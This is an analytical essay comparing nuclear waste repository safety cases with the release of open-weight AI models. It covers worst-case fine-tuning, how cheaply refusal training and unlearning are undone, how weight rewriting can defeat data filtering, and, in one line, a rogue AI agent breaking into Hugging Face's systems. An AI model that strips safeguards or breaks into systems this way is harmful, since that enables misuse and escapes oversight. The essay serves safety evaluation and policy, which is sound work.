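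They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to perform better in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

They compared the modified gpt-oss with two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level of dangerous capability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3 overall in both fields. The second baseline was a group of open models that other developers had already released. Compared with those, the modified gpt-oss might add a little biological capability, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed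 to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The two comparisons support different claims. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance and o3 was below it, so the finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is indirect evidence that gpt-oss met a fixed standard. The comparison with other open models is about marginal risk, so its result would have changed if a competitor had released a stronger or weaker model that summer.

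The study improves on a common safety test in which the developer checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. Those refusals are weak evidence of what the model will do after modifiers retrain it. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than almost any outside group, so it could plausibly imitate a strong modifier. As with SKB's borehole, nobody had to estimate how likely such a modification was.

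But a borehole is a much easier thing to stylise. Once SKB has chosen the length of the core and the waste it comes from, physics largely determines the dose. OpenAI had to search for the most harmful version of its model, and a search can miss something. In the terms used earlier, if the best method the researchers tried gives a performance of P(w, m), then

C(w, t) ≥ P(w, m)

The test shows only that modifiers can reach at least this level. A different training method or a better harness might have produced a more capable model even in 2025.

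The study is also limited to biology and cybersecurity, so it provides little evidence about fraud or manipulation. It measures performance on tests, and one still has to infer how much real harm would follow. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method, but it ran the test and made the decision itself, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

It is also unclear whether the developers of later and stronger open models have repeated the exercise, and OpenAI's favourable result does not apply to those models. Such tests are most useful before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights, but Epoch AI's Firefox test of GLM-5.3 used weights that anyone could already download.

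A developer who does repeat the test should imitate the most capable person who is likely to modify the weights and publish the result, since that person's work will be available to all other modifiers. For repositories, Minon says that stylised scenarios for shallow disposal should not include extreme practices, and HIDRA recommends assuming present-day habits and technology. An ordinary driller is a sensible choice for a repository assessment, because an unusually skilled one would affect only one site.

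## Barriers in rock and safeguards in weights

OpenAI's worst-case test assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards. That assumption would be too pessimistic if a developer could build a model with several safeguards that rarely failed together. Repository designers rely on a similar idea, the multi-barrier concept, in which the clay and the rock should still keep the waste away from people if a canister leaks.

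### What each barrier does, and when

The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends describing a repository by its safety functions, because what protects people changes over time. A safety function is something the repository or one of its parts must do, such as keeping water away from the waste. Tight rock and clay seals can both do that, and a single part can have several functions. A steel canister contains all the waste while it is intact, and after it has corroded through, the rust can still bind some of the atoms that escape.

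| Part | What it does | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Canister | Contains all the radioactive atoms | From the start, above all while the waste is hot |
| Bentonite buffer | Protects the canister from rock movements and microbes, and slows any atoms that escape | Before and after the canister fails |
| Waste form | Dissolves slowly, so most of the atoms get out slowly | Once water has reached the waste |
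| Rock | Keeps people away from the waste, gives the other parts stable conditions, and slows escaped atoms | The first two always, the third only after a leak |

Heat from fresh waste causes interacting changes in the clay, rock and groundwater that researchers only partly understand. If the canister stays intact during this hot period, which lasts at least several hundred years, the safety case doesn't depend on understanding those changes in detail. By the time anything escapes, the repository is changing more slowly and is easier to model.

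Countries differ in how long they expect a canister to last. The Finnish and Swedish programmes expect their copper canisters to contain all the waste for more than a million years, or for more than a thousand years under pessimistic assumptions about manufacturing defects. The French programme expects its stainless steel canisters to last 1,000 to 10,000 years. Finland and Sweden rely more on the canister because water can flow through fractures in their granite. France can rely more on the rock because it has chosen clay rock, through which water barely moves. The agency calls granite's ability to slow escaped atoms a latent function, because it may go unused for the whole period that the safety case covers.

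### Why the mechanisms have to differ

Suppose that a repository has three barriers and that each has a 1% chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

Now add a 0.1% chance of some event that destroys all three at once. Writing c for the chance of that event and p for the chance of each separate failure, the chance of total failure becomes

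c + (1 − c) × p³ ≈ 1 in 1,000

The shared cause now accounts for almost all of the risk, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help.

For this reason, the agency wants safety functions to depend on a range of physical and chemical phenomena. Copper corrodes when certain chemicals reach it, clay can stop swelling if its minerals change, and rock protects people less if a fast channel for groundwater opens. Few events would cause all three failures, but a large earthquake or an ice sheet might affect several barriers, which is one reason to choose the site carefully.

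### Is the redundancy real?

A system has redundancy if it still works after one part has failed. In *Final thoughts*, Ewing and Grambow (2025), who had worked on waste forms for many years, argued that repository engineers often neglect the redundancy they have. In many safety analyses, calculated doses stay below the limit even if the waste dissolves instantly once the canister has corroded, so some engineers conclude that the waste form matters little.

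If an analyst removes a barrier such as the waste form from the calculation and the dose stays low, the barrier may be useless, or it may be a working backup for the rock. To find out which, the analyst would also have to weaken the rock in the calculation and see how much the waste form then protects people.

Ewing and Grambow think an effective redundant barrier adds more confidence than a larger calculated safety margin. Lowering the calculated dose from 100 times below the limit to 10,000 times below it would not make people trust the analysis more, presumably because they would still be trusting the same model. But barriers are redundant only if they provide comparable protection over the same period. Glass might hold its waste for about 100,000 years and clay rock for millions, so even in a good case the redundancy would last for only the first 100,000 years.

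They also describe a misuse of the concept. When new research suggests that a barrier is weaker than expected, people sometimes reply that the other barriers will make up for it. Someone who says this about the canister, the clay and the rock in turn has excused each barrier by relying on the others, and can no longer claim that the barriers provide redundancy.

*Rock solid* (Wallace, 2025), a harsher review written for Greenpeace Switzerland, argues that the processes in a repository interact too much for the barriers to act independently. Corroding steel produces gas, which could damage both the clay and the rock. Water from cement can reduce the clay's ability to swell, and damaged clay may no longer protect the canister. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, so the review presents a critic's case, but it draws largely on journal papers.

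In one example, Wallace quotes a Belgian regulator as saying that safety assessments usually disregard how heat affects the movement of atoms through the rock, because they assume that the canister contains everything during the hot period. She objects that canisters in clay rock are designed to last 1,000 years, while the repository takes about 100,000 years to return to its normal temperature. Much of the later warming is probably mild, so the omission may do little harm, but the assessors' claim about the rock still depends on their claim about the canister.

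Wallace goes too far in saying that the multi-barrier concept presumes independent barriers. The Nuclear Energy Agency tells designers to avoid letting one part damage another, for example through gas from corrosion. Ewing and Grambow say outright that redundant barriers need not be independent, since clay helps slow the dissolution of glass by letting little water reach it. But Wallace's examples are a good reason not to multiply the barriers' separate chances of failure. If the canister has a 1% chance of failing, and its failure raises the clay's chance from 1% to 30%, the chance that both fail is 0.3%, not 0.01%.

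The barriers in a repository probably provide real redundancy, but less than their number suggests. Because those barriers aren't completely independent, it would be unfair to require the safeguards in model weights to be. A reasonable test is whether the safeguards fail for different reasons, and whether anyone has studied how they fail together.

### Safeguards added after the main training

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. The number of steps is only a rough measure of effort, because steps vary in how much computation they need and the count leaves out the work of obtaining the examples.

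Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, so someone modifying the model only has to make it willing to answer. Casper and colleagues report that even leading safety fine-tuning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that fine-tuning methods meant to suppress dangerous abilities and resist tampering fail within dozens of examples and a few minutes.

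Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One of the best is circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own method. Circuit breaking trains the model to change its internal activity on harmful text while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. People who modify a model can usually undo unlearning within several hundred training steps. They may even do so by accident, since circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. As an explanation, *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

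Some developers train models to resist tampering, for example by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model to withstand them. They often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, other researchers who attack the same kinds of safeguard find that they resist several hundred steps of fine-tuning at most. One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow class of attacks, while outside testers can choose different ones. Models that withstand more tampering tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

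Researchers also differ in which attacks they try and how they measure success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation, offers a common set of tests, and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Developers rarely publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

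### *Deep Ignorance*: never teaching the model

Filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

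The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. For the final stage, a milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and keep those that seemed harmless. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The study used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology and did not measure the ability to make a weapon. The researchers had to revise the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

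The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

The full attack of ten thousand fine-tuning steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Casper and colleagues think thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

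Good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The benchmark's creators spent over $200,000 on its questions and data. Based on this figure, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a modifier might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a suitable collection. They acknowledge that nobody knows how effectiveness depends on the effort put into the data. If someone shares their collection, others don't have to assemble their own.

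The main gap in filtering is that people can give the model the information it lacks. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the supplied text, so the two safeguards seemed to complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text, every combination of safeguards failed.

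O'Brien and colleagues say that a person who can find the right paper hardly needs the model. This is only partly true, because a model could still help that person understand the paper or connect it with others. Human experts search better than novices, so a model without the relevant knowledge may also be worse at finding the right sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

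Filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity, perhaps because the knowledge appears in only a small share of documents. Filtering may be hard to use against computer attacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how developers filter, and OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective in gpt-oss.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false facts about the dangerous subjects. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents, which were still about biology, helped the models guess the right answers.

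All of these results come from fairly small models without chat training, tested on multiple-choice questions. Like OpenAI's worst-case test, the attacks show only the minimum that someone modifying the model could achieve.

### Removing information does not guarantee resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a developer cannot generally assume that what a model never learned will be slow to recover, although *Deep Ignorance* might suggest this. They ask whether a developer could guarantee a minimum number of recovery steps from only the information left in the model at release.

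They use mutual information as their measure, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. For filtering, the two things are the released weights and the excluded data. For unlearning, the two things are the correct answer to a question and the model's internal representation of that question.

A tiny model from the paper illustrates the problem. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and it has two weights, a and b:

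output = a × b × x

The capability to be removed is returning x. If a = 0 and b = 1, or if both weights are 0, the output is always 0, so neither model's output contains any information about the right answer.

Now train each model to reduce its error, which is ½(ab − 1)². With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent, the standard way of training, changes the weights by

change in a = (1 − ab) × b

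change in b = (1 − ab) × a

If a starts at 0 and b at 1, the first step adds 1 to a and leaves b unchanged. Both weights are then 1, and the model is perfect. If both weights start at 0, neither changes, so the model never learns anything this way. The two models contain the same information at release, but only the first recovers.

A guarantee based only on that information would have to hold for both models, so it could not ensure more than one step. Rosati and colleagues give a similar example for filtering, in which the model is never trained on the excluded data but still learns the task in one step because its input already has the structure the task needs.

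The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The modifier uses fine-tuning, and the guarantee counts steps. Any preparation before the first step is free.
- The developer's guarantee uses mutual information at release and nothing else.
- The guarantee has to cover every model in a class that includes artificial ones like this.
- For filtering, the excluded data are statistically independent of the data that remain.

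The paper rules out one kind of guarantee, but it does not prove that every filtered model is easy to attack, and it notes that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down. A developer could perhaps prove a guarantee by assuming more about how the attack proceeds, but it would cover only attacks that meet those assumptions.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights to change how quickly a model learns without changing its answers, which took little compute and no extra data. They then fine-tuned each version three times, for 293 steps each time.

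| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous text, looked more resistant than the original filtered model.

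In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the researchers wrote down the weights, which seems too strong. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though with three runs each this could be chance. They also compared a sped-up filtered model with an ordinary unfiltered one, but the same treatment might have sped up the unfiltered model too. Their runs lasted 293 steps, far fewer than 10,000, and later in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this number of steps.

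Even so, the result makes the 10,000-step figure less reassuring, because that figure came from models in their original form, and someone modifying a model can change its form first. In a separate test on a very small language model, one rewriting of the model cut recovery after unlearning from 280 steps to 25, although this was a single run.

### Do safeguards in weights fail separately?

The safeguards work in somewhat different ways. Refusal training affects whether a model complies with harmful requests, filtering affects what information it learns in training, and circuit breaking affects whether it can use information in its prompt. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model gets a model that complies but lacks the information needed to help. In repository terms, filtering has a latent function, because it provides protection if the refusals are removed, as the rock does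 if the canister fails.

All of these safeguards are stored in the same weights, and someone modifying the model can change every weight. One round of further training could restore both the model's compliance with harmful requests and the knowledge removed from it. Repositories have a similar weakness, because one borehole can pass through rock, clay and canister, but a driller would do this by accident, while people who modify models target the safeguards deliberately.

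This changes the arithmetic. For independent accidents, designers multiply probabilities, so two barriers that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in 10,000. A determined modifier pays to defeat the safeguards one after another. If they cost c₁ and c₂ to remove, then

cost of removing both ≤ c₁ + c₂

If one intervention removes two safeguards, defeating both may cost no more than defeating the harder one. Two safeguards that each cost $100 to defeat therefore cost at most $200 to defeat together. If the total is the full $200, they stop someone with $150 to spend but not someone with $500.

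Ewing and Grambow's condition for redundancy, comparable capacity over the same period, is also hard to meet. Suppose refusal training takes 100 steps to undo and filtering takes 10,000. Together they take at most 10,100 steps, so refusal training adds at most 1% to the effort and is not a useful backup for filtering. It is still worth having because it stops people who never modify the model.

Adding up the effort needed to defeat each safeguard underestimates their combined protection if defeating them takes different skills. If one person in ten can defeat the first and one in ten can defeat the second, perhaps only one in a hundred can defeat both. This protects people only until someone who has defeated both publishes an unrestricted model.

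### Corrosion does not learn

Published research can also help people defeat a safeguard, but it does not make copper corrode faster. Scientists may still be wrong about the corrosion rate. Wallace says they disagree about it, and she reports that experiments in underground laboratories sometimes reveal processes nobody had considered. Researchers can check some of their claims against nature. Volcanic glass from the ocean floor confirms that glass dissolves slowly in confined spaces, and rock at Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactors once ran, provides evidence about how spent fuel behaves over billions of years.

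A safeguard's tamper resistance depends on the methods that modifiers know. If M(t) is again the set of methods known at time t, the cost of removing a safeguard is

R(t) = the lowest cost of any successful method in M(t)

By the same reasoning as for reachable capability, new discoveries can lower R but never raise it. Cheaper computing lowers it as well.

The figure of 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was the best available in August 2025. Fourteen months later, another group published a method that needs few resources and makes the same filtered model learn faster. Researchers need to publish such attacks to show how well safeguards work, but people who want to modify the model can read the papers too.

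### Several safeguards, but no multiplied probabilities

The principle of using several independent barriers carries over best to accidental damage. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its customer records may weaken the refusals without noticing, but it probably won't teach the model the biology that was filtered out of its training data. This resembles the repository case because nobody is trying to get past the safeguards, and they fail for different reasons. The encyclopaedia experiment directly supports this, because the same harmless training that defeated circuit breaking did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

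Only a weaker form of the principle holds against people who deliberately modify a model. Several safeguards together can make misuse harder, stop people with little skill or money, and cover gaps that a single safeguard would leave. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects combinations to reduce risk, but warns that no current method offers a hard guarantee. A developer should not multiply the safeguards' separate failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail, and should test the safeguards against attacks that combine methods.

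A developer could still describe its safeguards the way repository engineers describe barriers, stating for each one its function, the easiest known way to defeat it, the date of the test, and which other safeguards the same attack would defeat. For many current models, the developer would have to report that refusal training can be defeated with a few minutes of work. Where filtering is practical, it deserves more weight than refusal training because it adds delay and expense for an attacker, but it can't be relied on, as a repository's rock can, to hold when everything else has failed. The need for laboratory materials is closer to an independent barrier, because fine-tuning can't remove it.

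## What can still be done after sealing or release

Modifiers can probably defeat any safeguard inside released weights, so a lot depends on what people can still do afterwards. Repository planners expect their barriers to hold for much longer, but they also have to decide how much room to leave for correcting a mistake. Discussions of both cases often run four abilities together:

- Reversing a decision means stopping or undoing a step, for example by reopening a tunnel that workers have just backfilled.
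- Retrieving the object means getting back the waste, or every copy of the weights.
- Monitoring means finding out where the object is and what is happening to it.
- Protecting people means reducing the harm while the object stays where it is, for example by telling a village to stop drinking from a well.

A government can have one of these abilities without the others. It might detect a leak it cannot stop, or close a well above waste it cannot afford to dig up. These abilities weaken as oversight of a repository declines. The last column of the table applies the same headings to released weights.

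| | Repository before closure | After closure, while people remember it | After people have forgotten it | Weights after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the decision | Possible at every step | Only by reopening the facility | Nobody knows there is a decision to reverse | The developer can only stop offering its own copy |
| Retrieving the object | Possible while the tunnels are open | Possible by mining | Physically possible if somebody finds it | Impossible to complete |
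| Monitoring | Underground and from the surface | From the surface, if society keeps it up | None | Mostly limited to public copies |
| Protecting people | Barriers and active measures | Barriers and active measures | Barriers only | Removable safeguards and society's own defences |

### Keeping the tunnels open

Weiss and colleagues describe a repository's life as a series of decisions: to choose the site, start building, begin disposal, stop bringing in waste, backfill some of the tunnels and close the facility. At each point the authorities can stop or turn back. While the tunnels are open, workers can probably take canisters out with much the same equipment that put them in. There is far less room to improve the design, because very little about the engineered barriers can be changed once the waste is in place.

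A country could keep its repository open for a century or more, in case somebody finds a better method or a use for the spent fuel. The Nuclear Energy Agency treats this as an ethical choice. A long open period gives later generations more freedom to decide but also more of the responsibility, and countries may balance the two differently.

An open repository is also less safe than a closed one in that it depends on people to pump out water, maintain the tunnels and guard the entrance. If a war or an economic collapse drove them away, they would leave behind waste with unfinished barriers.

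### Digging up sealed waste

Retrieval gets much harder after closure, but it remains physically possible because the waste is in one known place. To recover a canister from Onkalo, miners would have to reopen a route to tunnels more than 400 metres down, dig out the backfill and free the canister from swollen clay. Weiss and colleagues note that people need to handle such waste remotely for hundreds or thousands of years. Radioactive atoms that had escaped into the groundwater would be hard to recover, so retrieval works best before a canister leaks.

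Retrieving only some of the waste would still help. If miners recovered 2,900 of 3,000 equally loaded canisters, about 97% of the waste would be out of the ground.

Authorities who still know about the repository can also protect people without touching the waste. For a severe event the designers did not plan for, Weiss and colleagues give a reference level of 20 to 100 millisieverts for the first year, and a few millisieverts a year if the contamination lasts. A government might meet these levels by closing wells or restricting farming.

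But a safety case cannot count on any of this, because it has to rely on passive safety.

### Why controls and records count for only a few centuries

Assessors rely on controls and records for a few hundred years at most. SKB, for instance, assumes that people might forget its SFR repository as early as 300 years after closure. American rules let assessors count on active controls, such as guards and fences, for no more than 100 years after disposal.

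This is not a prediction that the archives will burn in year 301. Weiss and colleagues still make it a primary objective to preserve the memory of the site. The limit concerns what anyone can demonstrate. If a control has a constant chance a of ending in any given year, the chance that it still exists after t years is

(1 − a)^t

If the annual probability of loss, a, is 0.5%, the chance of survival is 61% after 100 years, 22% after 300 and less than 1% after 1,000. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a would have to be below about 1 in 95,000. Nothing in the history of governments and archives supports a figure that low. The person about to drill also has to read and understand the record, which is harder to ensure than its physical survival.

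A few centuries of credit is still useful, because most of the direct radiation from spent fuel fades during that time.

Controls over weights can lapse much sooner. The Hugging Face model card for *GLM-5.3*, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, listed 410,074 downloads in a month, or roughly 570 an hour. Some of these were probably repeat downloads by the same systems. Still, if Z.ai had found a serious problem a day after release, it would have been too late to rely on controlling downloads.

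### Recalling, tracing and repairing weights

Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy of a model and that each independently has a 99% chance of complying with a request to delete it. The chance that all the copies disappear is

0.99^1000 ≈ 1 in 23,000

If 1,000 copies of a model's weights existed and each had a 99% chance of being deleted, ten would survive on average, and anyone with one of them could replace the 990 deleted copies in an afternoon. The model's whole capability would therefore remain available, whereas recovering 97% of a repository's canisters removes 97% of the waste. In practice, the developer would not know how many copies existed.

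Hosting platforms can still make a released model harder to find, and the UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow its spread. Tse and colleagues consider platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining place to check users' identities and monitor use. Like takedowns, these checks mostly stop casual users.

Tracing is meant to establish where a derivative model came from. Some methods infer which base model a variant descends from, while others put a watermark into the weights that should survive modification. Researchers have also proposed mapping public models into a searchable atlas. The institute compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, since a determined person can avoid leaving a trace but many people will leave one. It thinks the main obstacle to wider use is getting the platforms to build in the tools.

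So far, tracing has helped people identify derivatives more than control them. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload a modified model do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use. The page for GLM-5.3 listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but such lists cannot include derivatives kept on private servers.

A developer can also publish a repaired version. The institute suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one so that the harmful version becomes obsolete sooner. This could help the company that accidentally weakened its chatbot's safeguards, if it hears about the repair and installs it, but a criminal who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

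Licences give the developer some influence over businesses, which have customers and a reputation to lose. GLM-5.3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to hosted models to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Licences have much less force against others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

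### A society that can respond

A repository has to be safe for people who may have forgotten it and can do nothing to help, but AI has the advantage that weights are released into a society that knows about them and can adapt. Software companies can fix flaws that a model might find, and DNA synthesis firms can check orders for dangerous sequences. Defenders can also use the weights.

In July 2026, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai has also announced a programme to audit open-source software. According to IlSoftware.it, the company claims to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Somebody still has to fix each flaw and get users to install the fix.

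In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against relying on restriction. When governments or companies restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people move to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can check what they do. Restriction would also hurt countries that cannot train their own models but could adapt and run released ones. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs.

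His evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases concern chips and office software, so they do not show what happens when a developer withholds a particular set of weights. Someone would have to steal those weights from the developer's servers before anyone could smuggle them.

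Gomes wants to build the control into AI chips rather than rely on society to adapt. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in with an authority at intervals. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. He admits that older chips without these features will remain in use for years.

In repository terms, this would be active control, because it depends on an authority continuing to operate and chipmakers continuing to cooperate. One of his proposed rules would also be hard to reconcile with open release in the usual sense, because it would tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without authorisation.

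### Whose promise is it?

Relying on adaptation requires defenders to keep ahead of misuse, which the developer cannot promise. Özcan and colleagues want investment in society's preparedness, but they warn that the lack of any widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

Software repair shows how the race can go wrong. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. Let u be the time users take to install a fix and x the time an attacker takes to turn it into an exploit. Users are exposed for

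u − x, if u is greater than x

If users take 20 days to install a fix and attackers take 15 days to exploit the flaw, the exposure lasts 5 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure grows to 19 days, and users would have to install the fix 14 days sooner to bring it back to 5. Using the same model to find more flaws would not shorten the exposure, because somebody still has to distribute and install every fix.

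Defenders may also have less warning than before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Companies with access to the strongest closed models can use that time to look for flaws in their own products. Volunteers who maintain widely used programs may have no such access, which is a fair argument for giving them an open model.

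Little can be done about some harms after release. No software update protects a person from a fake sexual image. DNA screening obstructs one route to a biological weapon, but only if the supplier does it. Tse and colleagues say that the same capability can be tolerable in one society and intolerable in another, depending on how well each can absorb the harm. Since anyone can download the weights from anywhere, a developer cannot release them only to well-prepared societies.

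A developer can still reasonably count some of society's defences in its safety case. Before release, it could check whether software companies have repaired the flaws its model found and whether the large DNA suppliers screen their orders. Outsiders could verify these claims because they are about the present. A safety case should not depend on a claim that defenders will keep up for the next five years, which is closer to assuming that guards will patrol a repository for 5,000 years.

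### Making the reversible decisions first

Repository operators can still make reversible decisions after the first waste goes underground, because they can retrieve the canisters. An AI developer has to make all its reversible decisions before it publishes the weights. It can start with a hosted model, then give vetted researchers access to the weights under controlled conditions, and publish them only if the results are good.

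The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring use at each stage of release. Monitoring a hosted model can reveal a lot about ordinary misuse, but it does not show what people will do once they can change the weights. Finding that out requires outside testers who can modify the model. The institute considers these full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with filtering the training data.

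OpenAI used a different kind of staging for GPT-2 in 2019. In February it announced a language model with 1.5 billion weights but withheld the full version, mainly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, but it could use what it learned from a smaller model when deciding whether to release the next.

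By November, OpenAI no longer had much control over the outcome, because two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replication of the full model in August. GPT-2 also turned out to be too weak to do much damage, so its release provides little evidence about whether staging would have prevented serious harm from a stronger model.

GLM-5.3 was a harder case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

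The Standard quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay. Concordia AI has since written a risk framework with Z.ai, so he has an interest in the matter, but the precedent still seems useful.

That framework, by Tse and colleagues, describes an orderly release in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through Z.ai's programming interface followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The statement can show what the company planned, but not that it finished the evaluations.

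It is also unclear whether the partners got access first. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Z.ai's launch post offered initial access through the programming interface and a paid coding plan. Both accounts could be true if ordinary customers received a restricted version, since Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The model card does not resolve this. In it, Z.ai acknowledges that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and gives benchmark scores, but no results from the safety evaluations.

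During the delay, Z.ai said it was strengthening the safeguards, which included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the weights, and Anthropic, a competitor, later found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

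The two-week delay may still have helped the security partners, who could start looking for flaws before everyone else had the weights. But it was weak as a staged decision, because Z.ai had announced when it would end. Posiva, by contrast, has to finish its tests before it can open Onkalo. For the GLM-5.3 delay to work the same way, Z.ai would have had to say in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the weights, and preferably let somebody else judge whether the model had passed.

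## Trying to build a repository-style safety case for a release

Z.ai named no test result that would lead it to withhold GLM-5.3's weights, and a written safety case would have made that omission obvious. Since 2024, researchers have worked out what a safety case for an AI model might look like, but mostly for models that stay on the developer's servers.

### What AI researchers have proposed

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that define what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

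In their example, the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The rest of the example assumes a hosted model that users reach through a programming interface, with an AI assistant that reports suspicious activity to the staff. The developer allows a buffer for one year of better prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once progress uses up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

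Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model could cause a catastrophe, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The model could do harm but reliably behaves well.
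- **Deference:** the head of a security firm says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the model.

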